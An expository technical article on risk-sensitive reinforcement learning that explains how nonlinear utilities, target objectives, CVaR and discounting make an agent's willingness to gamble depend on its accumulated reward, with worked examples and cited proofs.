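# How an agent's willingness to take risks changes with the reward it has already collected

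## Objectives that are nonlinear in total reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a computer program, to make a series of decisions by scoring what follows each one. A game-playing program, for example, collects points. The usual aim is to collect as much as possible on average. An agent with that aim can ignore the points it already has, since nothing it does next will change them. Other aims make its willingness to take risks depend on its past luck. If all that matters is reaching some number of points by the end, an agent that is well short with little time left has nothing to lose by taking a big risk, while an agent that is nearly there has a lot to lose.

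### States, rewards and policies

At each step, the agent observes the *state* of its environment, such as the position on a board, and picks an *action*. It then receives a numerical *reward*, and the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance. In the standard model, the Markov decision process (MDP), the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which Barto defines in *Reinforcement Learning* as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. An *episode* is one complete run from a starting state to an end.

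The *total return* is the sum of all rewards in one episode. Researchers often discount it by multiplying each reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step that passes before it arrives. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent does better by reaching it sooner. When an episode has a fixed, known length, γ can be 1, which means no discounting.

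Partway through an episode, the total return splits into two pieces. One is the *accumulated reward*, z, the sum of rewards so far. The other is whatever is still to come; call it F. The standard objective is to maximize the expected total, meaning the average over everything chance might do, weighted by probability. Since z is already settled,

E[z + F] = z + E[F].

The same z appears in front of every action's score, so it cannot change which action scores best. The choice therefore depends only on F, and in an MDP the state and the time left contain all the available information about F.

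### Applying a utility to the total

Now put the total through a function U before averaging:

E[U(z + F)].

The *utility of total return*, U, assigns a value to each possible total, and the agent maximizes the expectation of that value. Unless U is a straight line, z generally cannot be moved outside the brackets, so the best action can depend on it. Current work such as *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this kind of problem "utility optimization".

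*Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, by Koenig, Muise and Sanner, motivates objectives that are nonlinear in total reward with high-stakes decisions that come up only once and with hard limits. For example, a lunar rover has to reach its science target before its energy runs out. A natural U for the rover is a step function that equals 1 if its total consumption stays within the limit and 0 otherwise, so finishing with a little energy to spare is worth as much as finishing with a lot.

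It matters a good deal where U goes. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish three places: on the average outcome over many episodes, on the total of each whole episode, and on each single reward. A company that processes thousands of videos a day may reasonably care about its average. A patient goes through a course of treatment once, and cares about the utility of that one outcome. If U is linear, all three placements lead to the same best policy. If it is nonlinear they can come apart. (With only one kind of reward and a U that always rises, putting U on the average changes nothing, because the policy with the highest average also has the highest utility of the average. Mertens and colleagues work with several rewards at once, where it does make a difference.)

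Applying U to each reward and adding up the results gives the wrong answer even in very simple cases, although it would allow the use of ordinary reinforcement learning. For example, if U is the square root, nine rewards of 1 make a total of 9, whose utility is 3, but the nine separate utilities add up to 9.

In an example from Mertens and colleagues, three employees rotate through three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance over 30 days. Ignoring random noise, the most skilled employee takes a dose of 17.5 units per day on the most toxic task. Under an S-shaped daily utility centred on 25 units, that dose scores about 0.98 out of 1. But if the employee does the task every day, the total dose is 525 units, and the utility for the month, centred on 400, is about 0.08, a problem that checking each day separately would miss.

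Choosing different rewards mostly can't get around this. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider two reward functions that assign a number to each state and action. They prove that if both rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order by total return, then one total equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a second constant. So no second reward function can have a total equal to, for instance, the logarithm of the first one's total. The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which covers nearly all practice. It also considers sequences that a particular environment rules out, so there can be exceptions within one known environment. If the states form a tree, so that only one route leads to each, a designer can build any transformation of the total into the rewards. But the designer then needs detailed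 knowledge of the environment, and the rewards would no longer produce the same behaviour in a different one.

### Concave, linear and convex utilities

Each extra point of reward adds as much utility as the last if U is *linear*, less if U is *concave*, and more if U is *convex*. Liu and Koenig (2012), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, match these shapes respectively to risk-neutral, risk-averse ("insurance holders") and risk-seeking ("lottery players") attitudes. In their example, an agent chooses between a certain $4.5 million and an even chance of $10 million or nothing, which has a higher mean of $5 million. Under the concave function U(w) = −0.9999997^w, where w is the money won, the gamble has an expected utility of −0.525 and the sure sum has a utility of −0.260, so the agent takes the sure sum.

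The next table compares a certain 5 points with an even chance of 11 points and an even chance of 9 points. Both gambles give nothing if they fail. Skalse and Abate use the first gamble to illustrate caution, and the second is the same gamble with a smaller prize.

| Utility of total x | Certain 5 | Even chance of 11 (mean 5.5) | Even chance of 9 (mean 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x (concave) | 2.24 | 1.66 | 1.50 |
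| x (linear) | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| x² (convex) | 25 | 60.5 | 40.5 |

In the last column, only the convex agent takes an even chance of 9 over the certain 5. This is a *mean-lowering gamble*, a risky option whose expected reward is below that of an available safe option. An agent is *risk-seeking* if it is willing to take such a gamble. The linear agent is not risk-seeking, since it takes the even chance of 11 only for the higher expected reward.

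If U is increasing and concave, the agent is never risk-seeking, no matter how much reward z it has already collected. Because U is concave, the expected utility of a gamble is at most the utility of receiving the gamble's mean for certain. Because U is also increasing, the agent never prefers a gamble to a safe option that gives more than the gamble's mean. Adding z to every outcome shifts the curve horizontally without changing its shape, so the argument holds for any z.

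Accumulated reward can still change how cautious such an agent is. With nothing collected, the square-root agent turns down the even chance of 11. With 100 points already collected, it narrowly accepts, because the gamble has an expected utility of 10.27 and the certain 5 has a utility of 10.25. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, expect people to behave similarly. They suggest that most people choosing between €50 for certain and a risky option that pays €150 or nothing would be readier to take the risk if they had already earned €1,000 than if they had earned nothing. They did not test this intuition, but it fits a concave U well, since a person with such a U can become less cautious as they get richer without seeking risk.

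Some philosophers object to treating risk attitude as only the curvature of U. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one certain cup to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very large upside. Expected utility has to describe both people with the same concave curve. Other objectives can express the second attitude by giving extra weight to bad outcomes. Researchers use one of these, conditional value at risk (CVaR), for artificial agents. CVaR is the average total return over a given fraction of episodes with the lowest returns, such as the worst 5%.

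### One decision with a target of 3 points

The dependence on past reward is easiest to see when the agent has a target. Suppose an agent needs a total of at least 3 points and has one step left. It can take a safe action that adds 1 point, or a gamble that adds 3 points with probability 1/4 and otherwise adds nothing. The gamble adds 0.75 points on average, less than the safe action, so an agent that maximizes the expected sum would never choose it.

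The *target objective* is to maximize the probability that total return reaches a given level. That is the same as maximizing E[U(total)] with U equal to 1 for totals of 3 or more and 0 for anything less. The chance of success depends on the points the agent brings to the last step:

| Accumulated reward z | Success if safe | Success if gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | gamble |
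| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | gamble |
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | safe |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | no difference |

With 2 points, the safe action is certain to reach the target, while the gamble reaches it a quarter of the time. With 0 points, the safe action leaves the agent on 1, which misses the target just as 0 would, so only the gamble can succeed. The state, actions, odds and time left are the same in both cases, so the best choice changes only because of the reward already collected, z.

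An agent is *behind* when it has accumulated less reward than it needs at that point to be on schedule for the target, and *ahead* when it has accumulated more. Here the agent can still collect one safe point, so it needs 2 to be on schedule. An agent with 0 or 1 is behind and gambles, while an agent with 2 is on schedule and plays safe. An agent with 3 has already reached the target, and no action it takes here can change that.

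The step-shaped U is neither concave nor convex. An agent below the target gains utility only by reaching it, which makes a long shot attractive, much as a convex curve would. An agent that can secure the target gains nothing from extra points but loses utility if it falls short, which favours caution. The same fixed objective therefore produces both attitudes to risk. Targets are more complicated to analyse when many steps remain.

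### Four premises behind the general claim

The general claim is that an agent facing the same options in the same state, with the same time left, will take different risks depending on the reward it has accumulated. For a trained agent to behave that way, four things have to hold:

1. The objective bends in the right way.
2. Luck makes accumulated reward vary at the same state and time.
3. The policy can see the running total.
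4. Training finds the policy that uses it.

Any of them can fail.

If U is linear, the reward already collected, z, does not affect the agent's choices. The same is true if U is exponential, for instance b^total with b above 1, because b^(z + F) equals b^z times b^F, and the factor b^z multiplies every action's score equally. Koenig and colleagues describe the exponentials as the only nonlinear utilities for which this happens. A concave U can make an agent more or less cautious as its total changes, as the square-root agent showed, but it can never make the agent take a gamble that lowers its expected total. The right shape for U therefore depends on the pattern one expects to find.

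If nothing in the environment is random, the shape of U hardly matters as long as U always increases. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the policies that maximize expected utility are then exactly those that maximize total reward, because each plan leads to a known total and an increasing U keeps those totals in the same order. Even in a random environment, the agent can ignore z if z is always the same whenever the agent faces a choice that depends on it. In the target example, if every route to the last step delivers 2 points, playing safe there is always optimal, and the agent doesn't need to track its reward to do so.

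The policy needs access to the accumulated reward. A *state-only policy* depends on the environment's state and the time, but not on the accumulated reward z. Suppose the agent reaches that last step with 2 points half the time and 0 points the other half, by chance. Under a state-only policy, it must treat both cases alike. It succeeds in 1/2 of episodes if it always plays safe, in 1/4 if it always gambles, and somewhere in between if it mixes the two at random. If the policy also depends on z, the agent can play safe with 2 points and gamble with 0, and it succeeds in 5/8 of episodes. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some problems even the best state-only policy is suboptimal, by 0.5 in expected utility in their example. The usual remedy is to give the policy an augmented state, which combines the environment's state with the accumulated reward.

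Even then, training has to discover what the extra number is good for. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, built a two-step problem to test this. The first step pays 1 or 0 on a fair coin flip. At the second, the agent chooses between a certain 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1.5 three times in four and otherwise nothing. The objective is CVaR over the worst quarter of episodes. Always gambling scores 0.5, and so does always playing safe. The best policy gambles after a 0 and plays safe after a 1, and scores 0.75. (This gamble has the higher mean, so taking it is not risk-seeking.)

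Wang and colleagues trained neural networks on the problem with three different algorithms, including a number that tracks the rewards so far among the inputs. All three algorithms eventually reached the best policy. Performance tended to level off at a state-only policy after about 2,000 training steps, and reached 0.75 only after about 8,000. The researchers suggest that state-only policies may be easier to learn, so training settles on them for a while. Stopping at the plateau would have produced an agent that ignored its past reward, even though the objective favoured using it. The problem had only two states and two steps, and the delay could well be longer where there is more to learn.

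## Adding accumulated reward to the state

Once accumulated reward is part of the state, ordinary planning methods can handle a nonlinear objective. The environment itself works exactly as before.

### The augmented decision process

Take an MDP that lasts T steps, with a utility U and no discounting, and change it in three ways:

1. The new state is the pair (s, z), where s is the environment's state and z is the accumulated reward. At the start, z = 0.
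2. When an action brings reward r and leads to s', the pair becomes (s', z + r).
3. The agent no longer receives the individual rewards. Instead, it receives U(z) once, at the end.

Adding the accumulated reward z to the state s still gives an MDP. The probabilities of the next state s' and reward r depend only on s and the action, and the new total is z + r, so the current pair (s, z) and the action determine the probabilities of the next pair. The expected payoff is E[U(total)], the agent's original objective.

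Dynamic programming, the standard way to solve an MDP, works backwards from the last step. Write V_t(s, z) for the highest expected utility the agent can achieve from time t onwards. Then

V_T(s, z) = U(z)

V_t(s, z) = max over actions of E[V_{t+1}(s', z + r)].

For each action, the second line computes the average value of the pairs that the action might lead to. It then keeps the highest of these averages. It has no separate reward term because z + r already includes the reward. Bäuerle and Rieder prove in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* that this recursion yields an optimal policy when U is continuous and strictly increasing. A step-shaped U is neither, but the recursion works for any U when there are finitely many states, actions and possible rewards.

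The earlier example with a target of 3 points had one step left. Suppose it has two. The safe action still adds 1 point, and the gamble still adds 3 points with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. The environment's state never changes, so the recursion only has to fill in a value for each total and each number of steps left:

| Accumulated reward z | One step left | Two steps left |
|---|---|---|
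| 0 | 1/4 (gamble) | 7/16 (gamble) |
| 1 | 1/4 (gamble) | 1 (safe) |
| 2 | 1 (safe) | 1 (either) |

Calculating the last column requires the values in the middle column. With 0 points and two steps left, a gamble reaches the target a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the agent still has 0 points and one step left, a state with a value of 1/4. The value of gambling is therefore 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16. Playing safe would leave the agent with 1 point and one step left, which has a value of only 1/4.

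V needs a time index because the best action can depend on how many steps are left, even when the state and the accumulated reward are the same. In the row for 1 point, an agent with two steps left should play safe, since two safe points are enough to reach 3. With one step left, a safe point would only bring the total to 2, so the agent should gamble.

### Paying the utility in instalments

A single payment at the end can make learning slow, since the agent has to work out which of its many actions earned it. An equivalent version pays the agent at every step for the change in utility:

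U(z + r) − U(z).

Writing z_t for the accumulated reward at time t, the payments over an episode add up to

[U(z_1) − U(z_0)] + [U(z_2) − U(z_1)] + … + [U(z_T) − U(z_{T−1})] = U(z_T) − U(z_0).

Each intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to the utility of the total reward minus U(0). The U(0) term is the same for every policy.

Suppose an agent with a square-root utility collects nine rewards of 1. The first reward adds 1 to its utility, the second adds √2 − 1 = 0.41, the third adds 0.32, and so on down to 0.17 for the ninth. These increases add up to 3, the square root of 9. Taking the square root of each reward separately gives a total of 9, because that method ignores what the agent has already collected.

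In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) use this construction to train agents from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Earlier work gave the whole utility as a reward at the end. When the utility is split across steps, existing algorithms for ordinary rewards need only minor changes to take the longer state as input. Kim and colleagues also argue that the denser feedback makes learning from samples easier, but how much denser it gets depends on U. If U only measures whether the total reaches a target, the reward at each step is 1 when the total reaches the target, −1 if a later penalty brings it back below, and 0 otherwise. An agent still short of the target therefore gets no more guidance than before.

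Skalse and Abate's proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only rewards that depend on the environment's state and the action, and the instalments also depend on z.

### Why the rest of the history adds nothing

An agent that knows its current state, the time and its accumulated reward gains nothing from also remembering past states, past actions or the order in which rewards arrived, if its objective depends only on the distribution of total return, meaning the possible totals and their probabilities. Lepel and Barakat (2024) prove this for episodes of fixed length in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*. They show that for any policy that uses the full history, there is another that uses only these three quantities and produces exactly the same distribution of totals.

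The proof builds the second policy from the first. The original policy may reach state s with accumulated reward z at time t through different histories, and it may choose different actions after them. Whichever history occurred, the new policy picks each action with the original's average probability across these histories, weighted by how likely each history is. For instance, if two equally likely histories lead to the same state with 2 points at the same time, and the original plays safe after one and gambles after the other, the new policy does each with probability 1/2.

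The rest is induction on time:

- At time 0, both policies have the same starting state and z = 0.
- Suppose that at time t they reach every pair (s, z) with the same probability. The new policy copies the average action probabilities at each pair, so every combination of state, total and action is also equally likely under both.
- Those three things determine the odds of the next pair. So the two policies also match at time t + 1.

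Repeating the argument through the last step gives the same distribution of final totals, and so the same score on any objective that depends only on those totals.

Lepel and Barakat assume that the state and action determine the reward, so only the next state is random. The same argument applies to random rewards if the agent observes each one and adds it to z.

The new policy loses the link between a particular history and the action that followed it, so the result may not cover an objective that depends on the route. Suppose there is a penalty if the running total ever drops below zero. Two episodes can reach the same state at the same time with the same total, even though only one of them dipped below zero along the way, and the best action may differ between them. Adding to the state whether the total has ever been below zero fixes this.

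### Probability weighting and randomized policies

An agent that maximizes expected utility never needs to flip a coin to choose between two actions. The expected utility of flipping the coin is the average of the two actions' values, so taking the better action does at least as well.

That changes if the objective distorts probabilities. Cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, distorts them by replacing the probability of doing better than a given level with a weight, typically one that exaggerates rare events. Lepel and Barakat give an example with a single decision. Action A pays 1 for certain, and action B pays 1.5 or 0 with equal probability. The weight of a probability p is 5p up to p = 0.1, so a 10% chance counts as 50%. Above that, the weight rises steadily to 1 at p = 1.

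Let p be the probability that the agent picks B. It then gets at least 1 with probability 1 − p/2, and gets the extra half point with probability p/2. The objective is therefore

weight(1 − p/2) + ½ × weight(p/2).

Always choosing A scores 1, and always choosing B scores 13/12, or about 1.08. Choosing B one time in five scores higher than either, at 43/36, or about 1.19. This mixed policy has a 10% chance of a reward of 1.5, which the weighting counts as 50%. No deterministic policy can give a 10% chance of that reward.

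Lepel and Barakat's sufficiency result still holds here, because the policies it considers may randomize, but the backward recursion can fail. In a version of the example where chance forces the agent to take B one time in five and otherwise lets it choose, B scores higher when the choice is evaluated alone, at 1.08 against 1 for A. Over the whole episode, however, choosing A gives a score of 1.19, while choosing B gives 1.08. A planner working backwards would wrongly choose B, because it would settle the choice before taking the rest of the episode into account.

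In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) call the missing property "indifference to mixtures". It requires that if one plan is at least as good as another from every augmented state, it remains at least as good when the starting state is random. They prove that without this property, choosing the best-looking action at each step can fail. Expected utility always has the property. For weighted probabilities, Lepel and Barakat instead adjust the policy gradually, using the returns of whole sampled episodes.

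### Discounting and the stock

The idea of summarizing the past in one variable dates back to Kreps (1977), who studied agents whose utility could depend on their complete history in *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria. II*. According to Bäuerle and Rieder, Kreps made such problems manageable with a "summary space", which holds what the agent needs from the past. Ávila Pires and colleagues trace the use of a running total of reward to one of Kreps's examples, which had no discounting.

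Discounting complicates the summary, because a point collected now is worth more than a point collected later. Let z_t be the discounted sum of the rewards before time t, and F_t the return from then on, discounted back to time t. The total return is

z_t + γ^t F_t.

To decide how much a future reward will add to its total, the agent needs γ^t as well as z_t. One solution is to express the past in present-day units. Define the *stock* as c_t = z_t / γ^t. Then

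total return = γ^t (c_t + F_t).

A new reward r adds γ^t r to the discounted sum, so the next stock is

c_{t+1} = (z_t + γ^t r) / γ^{t+1} = (c_t + r) / γ.

With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1 and then 2, the stock goes from 0 to 1.11 and then to 3.46. The discounted sum is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and dividing it by 0.9² = 0.81 gives the same 3.46. The stock grows even when no reward arrives, because past rewards become larger relative to rewards the agent can still earn.

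The stock doesn't have to start at zero. An agent that wants a discounted total of 3 can start at −3 and try to end up at zero or above. If its first reward is 1, the stock becomes −2/0.9 = −2.22, so it still needs 2.22 points in present-day units, more than the 2 that simple subtraction would give. Ávila Pires and colleagues use the starting value as an instruction. If the objective is to end as close to zero as possible and each apple is worth 1 point, then without discounting a starting stock of −3 tells an agent to collect three apples and −2 tells it to collect two. (They also train a neural network, DηN, to work this way.)

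The update goes back to *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011), which used it for discounted costs under a version of CVaR. The extra variable is "the current threshold beyond which costs matter". Each step subtracts the latest cost from the threshold and divides the result by the discount factor, which is the stock update with the sign reversed.

Because of the factor γ^t in front of the brackets, the stock alone is enough only if multiplying every possible outcome by γ never changes which of two distributions is better. A square-root utility meets this condition because √(γx) = √γ × √x, so every policy's score shrinks by the same proportion. A target also meets it, provided the agent starts with a stock of minus the target, because multiplying a number by γ doesn't move it across zero. The S-shaped utility for the monthly toxic dose, centred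 on 400 units, does not meet it, because halving every dose could move some outcomes from the steep part of the curve to the flat part while others stay on the same part.

For such utilities the agent can track the discounted sum and the current discount factor separately, as Bäuerle and Rieder proposed in 2014. Starting from z = 0 and w = 1, each step updates them to

z' = z + w r and w' = γw,

and the agent receives U(z) at the end. This works for any utility that meets Bäuerle and Rieder's conditions, at the price of a second extra variable. For power and logarithmic utilities they prove that the pair reduces to the ratio z/w. Since w = γ^t, that ratio is the stock. A policy that already sees the time gains nothing from w, because it can work out γ^t for itself.

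Even with the right variables in the state, choosing actions by one-step comparisons can fail when episodes have no final step. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe an agent that can either take 1 point and stop, or take nothing and continue. Future rewards are discounted, and the agent wants to maximize the probability that its return is above zero. Taking the point at any time, however late, puts the return above zero. Waiting one more step is therefore never worse than taking the point now, as long as the agent takes it eventually. An agent that relies on this comparison at every step can wait forever and collect nothing. The paper's guarantees for endless discounted problems require U to have a bounded slope, which rules out a sudden jump at a target. A deadline also removes the problem, because waiting at the last step forfeits the point.

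### How much larger the problem becomes

A table of values now needs an entry for every combination of state, time and accumulated reward. If each reward is 0 or 1 and there is no discounting, the growth is manageable, because only t + 1 totals are possible after t steps. A 100-step problem therefore multiplies the table's size by at most 101.

Other rewards can produce many more distinct totals. If each reward is 0 or 1 and the discount factor is 1/2, every reward sequence of a given length has a different discounted sum. After twenty steps there are more than a million possible sums, and each further step doubles the number.

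Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, limit the growth by rounding. They scale each reward to lie between 0 and 1, and after every step round the accumulated reward down to a multiple of some small number α. About T/α values remain. Their method also handles several kinds of reward at once, each with its own running total. With d kinds, they give the running time as proportional to

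|S|² |A| (T/α)^d,

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. A planner that considered every possible history would need time proportional to at least |S|^T. With 10 states and 100 steps, that is a 1 followed by 100 zeros.

How fine the rounding must be depends on the utility function. Suppose two totals that differ by less than δ always have utilities within ε of each other. With one kind of reward, rounding loses at most α per step, or αT over an episode of T steps. Setting α = δ/T keeps this loss within δ, and Peng and colleagues prove that the resulting policy comes within ε of the best possible expected utility. The slope of U(x) = ln(1 + x) is never above 1, so δ can equal ε. A 100-step problem with a permitted error of 0.1 then needs α = 0.001, or about 100,000 possible totals. That is feasible, but with three kinds of reward the same grid would have 10^15 combinations.

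The guarantee doesn't cover objectives that depend on reaching a target, because even a tiny rounding error can turn success into failure. If the target is 3, for example, rounding a total of 3 down to 2.999 counts as a miss. But if the rewards are whole numbers and there is no discounting, a grid of whole numbers represents every total exactly.

Coarse rounding often works in practice, but not reliably. Peng and colleagues tested their algorithm with α = 1, which is far too coarse for the guarantee to apply. In one task, a simulated taxi had to divide its trips fairly among two to five queues of passengers. In the other, an agent searched for resources among enemies. The algorithm had the highest average score in 19 of 22 combinations of task, number of reward types and utility. It clearly lost in one of the other three, which had two queues and a utility equal to the smaller of the two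 totals. There it scored 3.0, while a simple method that switched between single-queue policies scored 4.1.

### When the extra variable is redundant

The agent can sometimes drop z without losing anything, as with the linear and exponential utilities described earlier. For a linear U, the instalments are the original rewards multiplied by a constant.

In a deterministic environment with a known starting state, the best plan is a fixed list of actions, so the agent doesn't need z either. It does need to see the time, though. Peng and colleagues describe a taxi that is in neighbourhood A with three time intervals left and should serve one ride there and one in neighbourhood B. It has to pick up a passenger in the first interval, drive to B in the second, and pick up another passenger in the third. The taxi is in A at the start of both the first and second intervals but has to do different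 things, so a policy based only on location can't follow the plan.

Accumulated reward is also useless if the environment gives reward only when the episode ends. A chess program that receives 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss has z = 0 at every move. U can still affect its play, since a concave U makes a guaranteed draw more attractive relative to an even chance of winning or losing. But earlier rewards can't make the program bolder or more cautious, because there are none.

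A football-playing agent that is rewarded only for winning the match may well take more risks when it is a goal down, even with a linear U. The score is part of the environment's state, and the agent reacts to it as it would to any other feature of the game. Finding out whether past reward changes an agent's behaviour therefore requires checking what the reward is, not just whether the agent seems to be losing.

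Finally, the state may already contain the accumulated reward. In a casino game that Bäuerle and Rieder analyse, the state is the gambler's capital, and each reward is the change in capital from one bet. Adding z would therefore be redundant. The best bet can still depend on past winnings, but a policy based only on the environment's state can take them into account.

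## Which objectives make past reward matter, and in which direction

When the utility U is nonlinear, past gains can make the agent bolder, more cautious, or neither, depending on the shape of U.

### Exponential utilities

Past reward makes no difference when U is exponential, because z only multiplies every action's score by the same factor. The risk-averse version is U(x) = −exp(λx) with λ below zero, and the risk-seeking version is U(x) = exp(λx) with λ above zero, where exp(x) means e raised to the power x.

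A bet with an even chance of losing 4 points or gaining 6 gains 1 point on average. With λ = −0.1 and nothing collected, the agent turns it down, because declining has a utility of −1 and accepting has an expected utility of −½(exp(0.4) + exp(−0.6)) = −1.02. With 50 points already collected, both utilities are divided by about 148, so the agent still turns the bet down. An agent with λ = −0.05 is less cautious. With nothing collected, its expected utility is −0.98 if it accepts and −1 if it declines, so it accepts, and it would do the same with any other total.

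Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, explain this using the *certainty equivalent* of a gamble, the guaranteed amount that the agent values as much as the gamble. For λ = −0.1, the certainty equivalent of the bet is a loss of 0.20. Adding 50 points to both outcomes raises it by exactly 50. The same happens to every other option, so a planner can leave out the 50 points when comparing them.

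In the casino game that Bäuerle and Rieder analyse, the gambler's utility function determines whether the best stake changes with their capital. Suppose the gambler wins each even-money bet with probability 0.6. Under exponential utility with λ = −0.1, the best stake is about 2 units at any level of capital, if borrowing is allowed. Under logarithmic utility, the gambler should instead stake a fifth of their capital, which is 2 units out of 10 but 20 out of 100.

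An exponential gambler's bets can still grow with their winnings if the winnings change which bets are available. Suppose λ = 0.1, so the gambler is risk-seeking, and borrowing is not allowed. In a single game, someone with 1 unit should stake it if the chance of winning is above 47.5%, while someone with 20 units should stake all 20 if the chance is above 11.9%. The cutoffs differ because the stakes differ. If the stake had to be 1 unit, the cutoff would be 47.5% however much the gambler owned. A fair test for the effect of past reward therefore has to offer the same options each time.

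### No other continuous utility ignores the past

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that, without discounting, linear and exponential utilities are the only continuous, increasing ones for which past reward never matters. Adding a constant to U or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the agent's choices. To see the core of the proof, suppose that U is smooth and that past reward z never changes how the agent ranks two gambles.

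1. Take a coin flip between 0 and h points, and let φ(h) be its certainty equivalent when z = 0.
2. The agent is then indifferent between the flip and φ(h). As z can't change the ranking, it must be indifferent at every z: ½U(z) + ½U(z + h) = U(z + φ(h)).
3. Differentiate both sides with respect to h, then set h = 0. This gives ½U'(z) = φ'(0)U'(z), so φ'(0) = ½.
4. Differentiate again and set h = 0. This gives ½U''(z) = φ''(0)U'(z) + ¼U''(z), which simplifies to U''(z) = 4φ''(0) × U'(z).

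The second derivative of U is therefore a fixed multiple of the first, so U is a straight line if the multiple is zero and an exponential otherwise. An approximation argument extends the result to utilities that are continuous but not smooth.

For any other continuous U, the ranking of at least one pair of gambles depends on z. The agent might never face such a pair in a particular environment, so past reward won't necessarily matter there.

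Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reach a related result without assuming that the agent cares only about its total. They start from the standard axioms of expected utility and add one more, which they call memorylessness: putting the same past in front of two possible futures never changes which one the agent prefers. They prove that the utility of an episode must then have the form

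u(first step, then the rest) = r + m × u(the rest),

where r and the positive multiplier m depend only on the first step. Ordinary undiscounted reward has m = 1. For an exponential utility with λ = −0.1, written as 1 − exp(λx), a first reward of 5 contributes 0.39 and multiplies the utility of everything later by 0.61. The agent has less at stake from then on, but by the same proportion for every action.

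Past reward can matter for a different reason under objectives other than expected utility. In the two-step problem that Wang and colleagues built, the best policy for CVaR gambled after a 0 and played safe after a 1. This happened even though adding 5 points to every possible total raises CVaR by exactly 5, so a uniform shift never changes how CVaR ranks two distributions of total return. Past reward still matters because CVaR depends only on the worst episodes, and which episodes are the worst depends on what happens after both results of the first step. Ordinary backwards planning can therefore fail, as it can with weighted probabilities.

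Some researchers use exponential utilities in place of the objective they want because exponential utilities are convenient. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, do this for problems such as minimizing the probability that the total falls below some level. They compute the best policy for every λ up to zero, which yields a finite list, and pick the policy that gives the best bound on that probability. This policy is easy to compute and doesn't need to track z, but it can miss gambles that are worth taking only at some values of z. In the earlier example where an agent needs 3 points and reaches its last step with either 2 or 0, an exponential agent with any λ up to zero always takes the safe point. It succeeds in half of episodes, while the best policy succeeds in 5/8.

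### Discounting makes risk attitude depend on time

With discounting, the total return is z_t + γ^t F_t, so an exponential utility splits into

exp(λz_t) × exp(λγ^t F_t).

The first factor still cancels, so past reward still doesn't matter. But in the second factor, λγ^t replaces λ, which brings the agent closer to risk neutrality with every step. Suppose λ = −0.1 and γ = 0.9. At the start, the agent turns down the even chance of losing 4 or gaining 6. Seven steps later, its effective λ is about −0.048, and it accepts the same bet whatever reward it has collected in the meantime.

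If rewards are mostly positive, this agent takes more risks as its total reward grows, but the total doesn't cause the change. To test whether past reward affects an agent's risk-taking, an observer has to compare episodes that reach the same state at the same time with different totals.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, T A and colleagues, 2026) studies an alternative from the 1970s that removes the dependence on time by keeping the risk parameter fixed at every step. This changes the objective and can change the best policy. The paper tests it on a grid where an agent walks along a cliff, losing 1 point for each step and 30 for falling. The shortest route follows the row beside the cliff, where the agent has a 2% chance of slipping at each step. The top row is longer but has no slipping. Ordinary reinforcement learning learned the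 short route, while two algorithms for this alternative objective, with a strongly risk-averse setting, learned routes farther from the cliff. Their policies depended only on the agent's position, so past reward had no effect on how cautious the agent was.

### Absolute risk aversion predicts the direction

The proof above turned on the ratio of U'' to U'. Economists put a minus sign in front of it and call it *absolute risk aversion*:

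A(w) = −U''(w) / U'(w).

Here w is the agent's *wealth*, meaning whatever it started with plus its accumulated reward. A is positive where U is concave and negative where U is convex. Bäuerle and Rieder give an approximation that shows what it measures:

certainty equivalent ≈ mean − ½ × A × variance,

with A evaluated at the mean. The larger A is, the more an uncertain outcome loses in the agent's eyes. If A falls as wealth rises, gains make the agent bolder. If A rises with wealth, gains make it more cautious and losses make it bolder. If A is constant, U is linear or exponential and the past doesn't matter.

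An even chance of losing 4 or gaining 6 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 25, so an agent should accept it roughly when its absolute risk aversion, A, is below 0.08. A logarithmic utility has A = 1/w, where w is wealth. At a wealth of 5, accepting has an expected utility of ½(ln 1 + ln 11) = 1.20 and refusing has a utility of ln 5 = 1.61, so the agent refuses. At a wealth of 20, accepting gives 3.015 and refusing gives 2.996, so it accepts. The agent switches at a wealth of exactly 12, and the approximation puts the switch at 11.5.

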